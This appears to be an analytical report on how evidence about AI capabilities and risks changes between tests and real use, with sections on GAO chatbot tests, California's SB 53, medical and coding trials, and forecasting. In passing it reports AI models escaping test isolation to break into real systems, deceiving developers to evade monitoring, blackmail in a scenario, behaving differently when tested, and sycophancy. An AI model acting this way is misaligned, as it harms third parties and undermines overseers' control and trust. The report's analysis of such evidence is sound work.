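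| Gliha and Freeman | "Generative AI can plan attacks" | Any such system will do it |
| ABC News | "In test despite safeguards" | A test in which safeguards existed and didn't hold |

"Failed" is accurate if it means that the safeguards didn't keep a determined user from getting a plan, but misleading if it suggests that the chatbots answered straight away. FedScoop reports that, according to Walsh, one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. These categories add up to the whole, which leaves no room for harmful answers. Either the fractions are rough, or the company classed as benign some answers that became dangerous only in combination. The second explanation would fit GAO's finding that the platforms had assembled information that already existed.

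Senator Hassan, who had requested the study, went further than GAO. She said it made clear that the threat "is no longer theoretical" and that a major AI-planned attack would eventually happen unless Congress acted. The evidence from real use comes from outside the study. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with Claude. These cases are the right citation for "no longer theoretical". Walsh's conclusion that misuse is "a growing risk" also needs other support, because a single test can't show growth.

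### When officials rely on industry

GAO's other report that month, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), opens with a table of two "AI-leveraged cyberattacks", sourced to "GAO analysis of industry reporting". In the February case, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and reportedly broke into several devices. In the June case, the attacker had AI agents try out malicious code against security products in test environments. The June entry is evidence that an attacker used AI to develop malware, but it describes no victim, so counting each row as an attack could overstate the total.

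GAO handled a borrowed figure better in an earlier brief on malicious use, writing that "one academic study reported" that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. Readers can see that the figure comes from a study and describes a possibility, but they would need to check the study to find out whether anyone had measured what criminals spend.

Even careful wording can be misread. In written testimony for a June 2026 hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness said that Google and several other companies had "validated the potential" of AI to find software flaws and build exploits for them. In the next sentence, the witness said that exploits are the most common way into networks in the break-ins their organisation investigates. The first statement is about what AI can do, while the second is about real attacks, most of which may have involved no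 AI. Someone taking notes could easily merge the two and record that AI-built exploits are the most common way in.

### Two expert reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly separates capability from risk. On biological weapons, it explains that developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices. This describes a precaution, not a finding that the models do help. The report's passage on hacking also separates test results from real-world attacks.

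The report's summary blurs this distinction when it says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. The figure appears to come from the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The finalists' systems together, rather than any single agent, found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real code. Nobody could calculate such a percentage for software in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

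A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report states explicitly that policy should draw on experiments, modelling and the history of other industries as well as on observed harm. This is defensible because it doesn't present projections as observations. The report is less careful about recent events, treating developers' accounts of sharp capability gains as evidence that AI was adding to the risk of novices making weapons. Anthropic's evidence a month earlier consisted of better-scoring written plans and a rating the company had assigned because it couldn't rule the danger out. That evidence was a reason for caution, but it didn't measure any rise in risk.

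### Which stage triggers a legal duty

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and the European Commission had published its code of practice for general-purpose AI that July. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In their original versions, the two instruments attach duties to three different things:

| Trigger | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
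| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability or risk assessment | Large developers publish a summary when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's most serious risks before release |
| Incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
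| False statement | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information on request |

The duty to assess a model depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it, so it applies before any of the five stages, when no one has seen or even claimed a dangerous behaviour.

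SB 53's incident-reporting duties apply only after an event, which the law defines narrowly. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The blackmail scenario with the fictional engineer would therefore not be reportable, but similar deception during a developer's everyday work might be.

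The 2026 evaluation incidents don't fit these definitions neatly. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply, and it is debatable whether getting round the isolation counted as deception. The break-in fits more easily under the EU code, which has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches with a five-day reporting limit. However, the main model was internal-only, so it is unclear whether the code covered it.

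The White House's October 2026 order also uses an event as the trigger, requiring AI companies to report security incidents. Rules like this should depend less on whether the model was being tested than on whether it reached someone else's systems, because a company whose server an AI agent has entered needs the warning either way.

False-statement rules apply to the claims themselves. Under SB 53, a developer that found a catastrophic capability but announced that it had seen no sign of one would be taking a legal risk, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer can reduce that risk by distinguishing what it found from what it could not rule out. These rules would not have covered the ransomware statistic, which was not a developer's claim about its own model.

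### Should policy wait for evidence from use?

The case for waiting is that test results don't reliably predict how much harm will follow. GAO's test can't show how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could find alone, so a legislator who relied on the 80% figure would not have known the size of the problem. Rules are also harder to withdraw than working papers. If rules target the wrong danger, they may burden companies and users for years, and defenders may neglect the stolen passwords that Beaumont's colleagues keep finding.

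The case against waiting is strongest for harms that would be unacceptable even once. The California report notes that people didn't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Evidence of real harm also arrives late or not at all, since victims may not notice a break-in, as happened with two of the organisations that Claude models entered. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work, while acting late may leave people unprotected. The time available depends on how fast behaviours move from tests to ordinary use.

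Both sides have good reason to support duties to test, keep logs and report incidents, because these duties produce the evidence that the cautious side wants to wait for. They are also a burden, which is why SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers. A ban or an expensive restriction needs stronger evidence. For a moderate harm such as fraud, that should usually mean a rate measured in actual use. For a catastrophic harm, a well-documented demonstration may be enough if someone has set out the steps from the test to the harm and identified which are guesses. A law or official report that relies on a particular figure should cite the figure's original source, so that if the figure is withdrawn, someone knows which rule to review.

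## How much results change between tests and real use

A legislator who wants a rate from actual use will often find only test scores. Estimating that rate from a test score requires knowing how much to lower the score. A few research teams have measured the same ability under test conditions and then under conditions closer to real use. Most of these comparisons concern useful abilities, because researchers can ethically let volunteers ask a chatbot about a headache but can't let them use one to attack a hospital.

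### Medical advice with a person in the middle

The cleanest comparison is a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports the trial, using data from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider.

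Participants played the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

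The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, well below 95%, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only some of the necessary information. Second, in at least half of the conversations where the model did mention a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

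The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

This study only just counts as a field trial. The users were ordinary members of the public, but the illnesses were invented and nobody was frightened or in pain. The models tested are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them will do better too.

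### Microsoft's simulated cases

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios. Exam questions were also a poor guide to how human users performed, since some benchmark scores above 80% corresponded to results below 20% among those users.

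That is a reason to be careful with a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who debate a case and choose the next test. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a set of American emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

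The physicians' scores show that test conditions can understate human ability too. When the physicians could look things up, the system's advantage fell from nearly four times to a little over two.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", answers from the complete case file and, if the file doesn't contain a result, makes up one that fits the case. A third model grades the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

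So the simulation is careful, but its "patient" has a perfect memory and answers in clinical language. The step at which the Oxford participants lost about a quarter of the right answers is missing. Several other things remain untested:

- whether doctors would follow the system's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong
- how it compares with the specialists and teams who would normally handle such cases
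- how it deals with the many patients whose symptoms will pass by themselves
- whether anyone's health would improve

The evidence is therefore at the "demonstrated in a test" stage. A summary attached to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) says that the tool can "diagnose patients step by step", although the system was questioning another language model instead of patients. A study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should provide the missing comparison. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned.

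Applying the Oxford loss to Microsoft's 83% would be a mistake, because MAI-DxO is meant to help clinicians, who know which symptoms matter and would probably describe a case much better than a layperson. Clinicians might lose more accuracy when they use the model's answers. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

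### What developers believed and what the clock showed

The most famous comparison in software is between how much developers thought AI had sped them up and its measured effect. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. *AI coding tools and productivity* reports that 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, mostly using the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

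With AI, a task that would otherwise take these developers an hour would take about 71 minutes, but they would remember it as roughly 50. An employer who surveyed them would have concluded that the tools were a clear success. In the terms used here, the developers' estimate is a claim, and the measured time is a field trial result because the tasks came from real projects. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a 95% range of 2% to 39%.

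The result is also out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both ranges included no effect. METR (2026) explained in February that many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the trial probably underestimates the gain.

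METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, which have changed a great deal since, so it doesn't prove that current tools slow programmers down.

### Code that passes the tests

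METR also compared two ways of judging the same code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. The benchmark grades each solution automatically by running the project's tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written contributions to three projects.

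METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed SWE-bench. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejection rate at half to two-thirds, depending on the model. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

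Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to do the job. Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written code and adjusted for how often they rejected it.

Both figures are test results, since nobody was going to use the code, but the code was judged more realistically for the second. That figure may still understate what the agents can do, because a human developer whose work is rejected normally gets comments and tries again, and the agents got no second chance. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities.

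### Novices in the laboratory

Biology has no closely matched pair of results, but two trials from 2025 can be loosely compared. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and people with only the internet scored 25%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of practical laboratory work with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. Of the novices who could use the language models of the time, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

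That is about four people compared with five, which is too few to settle much. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with both no help and a worrying amount of help.

The most likely reason for the contrast with the written plans is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, which are hard to learn from text. But the tasks, models and participants also differed, which may explain part of the contrast. We also can't tell from the trial how much models from late 2026 would help a novice.

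### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs. The projects came from Upwork freelancers who had already completed them for money, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

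*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a success rate of 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. The latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported the update in July but gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

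The projects were real commissions, but no client was waiting for the work, so this is still a test. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, a large part of freelancing. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

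The index also includes results from human and AI judges for the same models. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its results agreed with the human verdicts on four older models. On two new models, the AI judge's success rates were more than twice the human figures, at 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

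For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents are bad at.

### Tests that come out too low

So far, models have mostly done better in tests than in real use. Test results can also be too low if the model has poor instructions, too few tools or too little money to spend.

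To measure the effect of instructions, Nori and colleagues tested each model with a minimal prompt and then inside MAI-DxO, which raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o3 gained less than average, rising from 78.6% to at most 85.5%. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier. Someone who tested only with the minimal prompt would have underestimated each model by a different amount.

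Tools and budgets also affect results. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled the software, test environments and limits on text length that it used for SWE-bench Verified. When it re-evaluated key models, their performance improved "significantly", according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The site's default graph now leaves out the older results. A better harness also raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 63% to 99.9%.

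The Center for AI Safety raised the Remote Labor Index's budget from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also gave the agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. These changes make the new scores a better measure of what the models can do. But the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% now reflects both better models and a better set-up, and nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed.

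Coding benchmarks are sometimes too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. Benchmarks can therefore fail good code, as well as pass code that maintainers would refuse. These two kinds of error don't cancel out, because they affect different solutions.

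Underestimates are worse when nobody tests for a behaviour at all. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, so the behaviour went almost directly from unnoticed to "observed in use".

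### The comparisons in one table

| Ability | Models and date | Result under the first condition | Result under the second condition | Likely cause of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a relevant medical condition | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, August to October 2024 | 94.9%, models alone | Under 34.5%, people using them | Users left out symptoms and didn't pick the right suggestion |
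| Choosing the right medical action | The same | 56.3%, models alone | Under 44.2%, people using them | The same |
| Diagnosing difficult cases | MAI-DxO, October 2026 | 83%, simulated cases | No result with real patients yet | Unknown |
| Speeding up experienced developers | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | 20% faster, developers' belief | 19% slower, measured | Developers misjudged their own speed |
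| Fixing real software problems | Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 | Passed automated tests | Maintainers would accept about half of those | Tests check only part of what makes code good |
| Helping novices in biology (loose match) | Opus 4, May 2025, then various models, June to August 2025 | 63% with AI and 25% without, written plans | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, laboratory tasks | Practical skill, and differences between the trials |
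| Freelance projects | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 17.9%, AI judge | 6.3%, human judges | The AI judge couldn't inspect the files properly |
| Freelance projects | Opus 4.8, 2026 | 18.8%, AI judge | 8.3%, human judges | The same |
| Diagnosing difficult cases | o3, 2025 | 78.6%, minimal prompt | Up to 85.5%, inside MAI-DxO | The minimal prompt didn't get the best out of the model |

Few of these rows include results from ordinary use. Most compare one kind of test with another, or a test with a planned study, so they don't measure how results change between a test or study and ordinary use.

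### Why no single discount works

No single rule, such as "halve the test score", fits even the first two rows of this table. Both rows come from the same people having the same conversations with the same models, yet the share of the models' test success that remained was at most 36% for naming a condition and at most 79% for choosing an action.

It helps to write down what the discount consists of. For the medical conditions in the Oxford trial, it was roughly this:

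*success with users = chance that the right answer comes up in the conversation × chance that it reaches the user's final answer*

With the trial's figures, that is about 0.69 × 0.50, or 34%. The terms depend on the setting. A coding agent that works directly from a written bug report doesn't depend on a worried patient's account, but a maintainer has to accept its work. A company that redesigned its chatbot to ask better questions could raise the first term without improving the model's medical knowledge.

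For deliberate misuse, the correction from test to real use can even exceed one. Most of the Oxford participants were probably content with one conversation, whereas an attacker can try again, switch tools and keep whatever works. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding can therefore be well above the test's success rate for a single attempt. Defenders, filters and the attacker's own incompetence lower that chance, and the net effect will differ between crimes.

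Multiplying a test score by a discount also fails when the score is zero. The result is still zero, even if a bad prompt or a tight budget caused it. GPT-4o's flattery had no score to discount because nobody had measured it.

A more refined rule, with a separate discount for each field, might not work. The Center for AI Safety tried something close to this. Even with one benchmark, one type of work and human verdicts to calibrate against, its correction came out two to three times too high on the next models. It also found that success doesn't fall as projects take people longer, so project length doesn't offer a simple way to adjust for difficulty. Agents finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

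The studies aren't a fair sample either. Researchers tend to run these comparisons when they suspect a gap, and large gaps get more attention than small ones. An average over the table would partly reflect what people chose to investigate.

People have to plan with something, and a rough correction is better than taking the test score at face value if the correction comes from a closely similar case. Someone who in late 2025 had an agent's SWE-bench score and wanted to know how much of its code maintainers would accept unrevised would have done better to halve the score than to believe it. But the same correction would be a bad guess for a medical chatbot, and it could be reckless for a dangerous capability, since the people most likely to misuse a model are also the most willing to work around whatever held it back in the test.

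If nobody has run a matched study, a writer can still report the score, the test conditions and the steps the test skipped. For example, a writer could say, "Microsoft's system scored 83% on simulated cases in October 2026, with no real patients and no doctors deciding whether to follow its advice."

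## How to use the stages in forecasts

A forecaster has to go beyond a test score and estimate how likely something is to happen by a given date, usually by answering a question that somebody will later *resolve*, or mark as yes or no. If the question doesn't specify the stage, two forecasters can agree completely about AI and still give very different numbers, because one is thinking of a laboratory demonstration and the other of an attack that locks a hospital's computers.

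A usable question specifies:

- the stage of evidence that will count
- the system version, or a rule for which versions count
- the release status
- the body or document that will settle the answer
- the deadline

Specifying the model version is difficult in long-range questions because nobody knows what the models of 2028 will be called. A rule such as "any model the public could use on the day of the attack" is better than a name, as long as whoever resolves the question records the version afterwards. The question also needs two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for its publication. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August, so a question that closed in June would have resolved wrongly.

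### One vague question and three clearer ones

The question "Will AI carry out a major cyberattack by 2028?" could close at the start or end of 2028. It also doesn't specify whether a simulated network counts, how much a person may help, or what makes an attack major. Where the three versions below concern real attacks, they define "major" using an existing category, the incidents that the UK's NCSC classes as nationally significant. All three cover events from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 and allow until 30 June 2029 for publication.

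| | Test question | Incident question | Share question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | Demonstrated in a test | Observed in use | Measured in use |
| What must happen | A model takes administrator control of a simulated company network while a security team tries to stop it, in at least half of ten or more runs | In at least one nationally significant incident, an AI agent gets from first access to theft or damage with nobody directing the individual steps | The same thing happens in at least 10% of nationally significant incidents over six months or more |
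| Version and release status | Any named version, released or not, with its safeguards recorded | Any version that attackers could obtain | Any version that attackers could obtain |
| Resolution source | A report by AISI | A public finding by the NCSC | NCSC figures with a numerator and a denominator |
| Illustrative probability | 80% | 21% | 6% |

The probabilities are invented, but they differ for good reasons. The test question depends mostly on AISI and the models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and by December two models had solved the institute's hardest existing range. The main doubt is whether models can evade people who are looking for them. The incident question also depends on a criminal, a victim and a successful investigation. The share question depends on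 someone counting as well, and the NCSC has published no such count so far.

If the answer to the share question is yes, the incident has happened at least once, so a yes to the share question can't be more likely than the incident itself. The test question has no such link to the others, because criminals could succeed before any laboratory builds the right test. A forecaster with these beliefs could answer the vague question with 80% or 6%, depending on how they read it.

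### Questions that forecasters have already faced

Real questions have often been closer to the vague version. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, 32 people forecast whether an attack that used large language models (LLMs) "in some important way" would occur before 30 September 2024. The community forecast was 35%, with a range from 25% to 63%, and the answer was no. A version with a deadline three months later, copied to a prediction market as Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, also resolved no. It defined the harm well, as a death, $10 million of damage, or a hospital, government facility or large company unable to carry on its basic functions, but it did not define "important". An attack by a gang that used a chatbot to polish its emails might have qualified, and some of the spread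 in the forecasts may have come from the wording.

The question was to be resolved using "credible sources". In September 2025 the MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware would have looked credible to most people, so a similar question open then could have resolved yes on a figure that the school soon withdrew. One of RAND's forecasting questions has the same weakness, since it resolves on "credible reporting" by major news organisations, among others. Its background section also repeats Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, which is still only a claim.

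Some forecasting questions depend on a developer's opinion of its own model. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024) asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would rate a system "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before safeguards. Nine forecasters at one point put the probability at 40%. They were predicting a company's decision as much as a capability, and the headline wording leaves unclear whether a precautionary rating counts. Astra's "Critical" cyber rating was only a precaution for most of August 2026, so a similar question about Astra closing in that period could reasonably have resolved either way.

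The word "deployed" also needs a definition. The prediction market *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs to the end of 2045, is about "a deployed AI system" and requires an official report or news coverage. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why the wording matters. The main model was internal-only, which suggests that the incident wouldn't count. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a product on sale, played a smaller part while running in a test with its filters off. Sol might count if "deployed" describes the product, but not if it describes the circumstances in which the model was running.

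Forecasters can also update on evidence from an earlier stage than they realise. OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* survey was still open, and people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. o3's announced score on the FrontierMath benchmark was already higher than the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. But the publicly released o3 scored about 10% on the benchmark, less than half the score OpenAI had announced. It was reasonable to update on the announcement, which contained information about what was possible, but forecasts should still have been higher for "the best score any developer announces" than for "the best score of a released model in an outside test".

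Official forecasts could use the same treatment. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. On the loosest reading, this may already have happened, because the FBI has described AI-assisted campaigns against critical sectors worldwide since October. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives a more specific NCSC assessment, that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale". This is a forecast about use, but nobody can resolve it without a number for "at scale".

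### Two surveys about biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study from July 2025 that kept the stages apart unusually well. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Then they made *conditional forecasts*, which are estimates of the same risk assuming something else has happened first.

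The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if by early 2026 an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that to take until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The condition was a demonstration in a test, and it had been met before the study was published.

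It is tempting to replace 0.3% with 1.5% and move on. A single forecaster's numbers have to satisfy this equation:

*overall risk = chance of the condition × risk if it is met + chance it isn't met × risk if it isn't met*

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk when the condition is met is 1.5%, the condition can have at most a 20% chance of being met, even if the risk is otherwise zero. Group medians don't have to obey this limit exactly, but it suggests that the 1.5% applied to a condition most respondents thought unlikely. When the condition is met years earlier than they expected, AI may be more dangerous than they thought, or the test may be easier to pass than they thought, which would make passing it weaker evidence of danger.

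A later survey gives some support to the second explanation. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about a nearly identical outcome after o3 had passed the threshold. Their median answer was again 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold jump, though they were a different group and some may not have known about o3.

These 77 people also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, in which 5.2% of novices with language models completed three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. Their median forecasts were 27% with language models and 12% with only the internet. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, at 16% and 8%, while virologists predicted 40% and 30%, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain much of the difference. After learning the results, 65 of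 the 77 estimated the outbreak risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They also considered what a future trial might show:

| Assumed success rate of novices with language models | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A tenfold better result in the trial raises the forecast risk only a little more than fourfold. That seems sensible, because someone who can complete the tasks still needs the intention to attack, the materials, a suitable pathogen and a way to avoid getting caught.

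### Breaking a forecast of harm into steps

The 21% for the incident question comes from writing such obstacles down. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model able to carry out the whole attack is within attackers' reach | 95% | 95% |
| Someone sets it on important UK organisations and leaves it to choose the steps | 90% | 86% |
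| At least one of these attacks becomes a nationally significant incident | 80% | 68% |
| Investigators can show that the AI chose the steps | 50% | 34% |
| The NCSC publishes the finding in time | 60% | 21% |

On these numbers, the event has a 68% chance of happening, and the question has a 21% chance of resolving yes. Someone planning a company's defences needs the 68% figure, while a forecaster who wants a good score needs the 21%. Anyone quoting the forecast should say which probability it is.

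The table also shows why an impressive test can barely change a forecast of harm. Another perfect score on a cyber range might raise the first step from 95% to 100% and the final figure from 21% to 22%. If the NCSC promised to publish every such finding, the final figure would rise to 34%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead in several well-known ways. The steps tend to be correlated, since more criminals will try to use models when the models are very capable, so each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Adding steps almost always lowers the result, and three more at 90% each would cut it by more than a quarter. A chain also covers only one route to a harm. If two independent routes to the same harm have a 5% chance each, the total chance is close to 10%.

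*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines two routes to an attack costing $100 billion. That would take a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, roughly ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. The paper found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make this possible. The limit seems to be the attackers' ability to run such an operation. Self-spreading malware has a more worrying record. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage from the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. A forecaster can therefore start from real cases for a $10 billion worm, but for a $100 billion blackout has to rely almost entirely on analysing the steps involved.

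### What test counts can and can't predict

For a single model's behaviour, the available evidence is often a count from tests, and sometimes that count is zero. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and the model never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

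*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%*

If people then use the model 10 million times, this bound still allows up to 30,000 cases. To lower the bound to 100 cases, the developer would need about 300,000 clean tests. The bound isn't a prediction, and the real number could be zero.

Even the 0.3% holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the developer ran 20 prompts 50 times each, and the model reacts to a given prompt the same way every time, there are only 20 independent observations and the bound is about 14%. Users will also try things that no tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass all 1,000. The bound can also overstate the risk, because tests designed to provoke failures may be more likely to cause them than ordinary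 use is.

A count above zero is just as easy to misuse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in 6 of 141,006 evaluation runs:

*6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.00004, or about 4 per 100,000*

Applied to 10 million uses, that rate would mean more than 400 break-ins, but the figure doesn't describe real use. The rate comes from misconfigured hacking tests run without the usual filters. Ordinary customers don't tell Claude to attack anything, but criminals do, and the rate could be too low for them.

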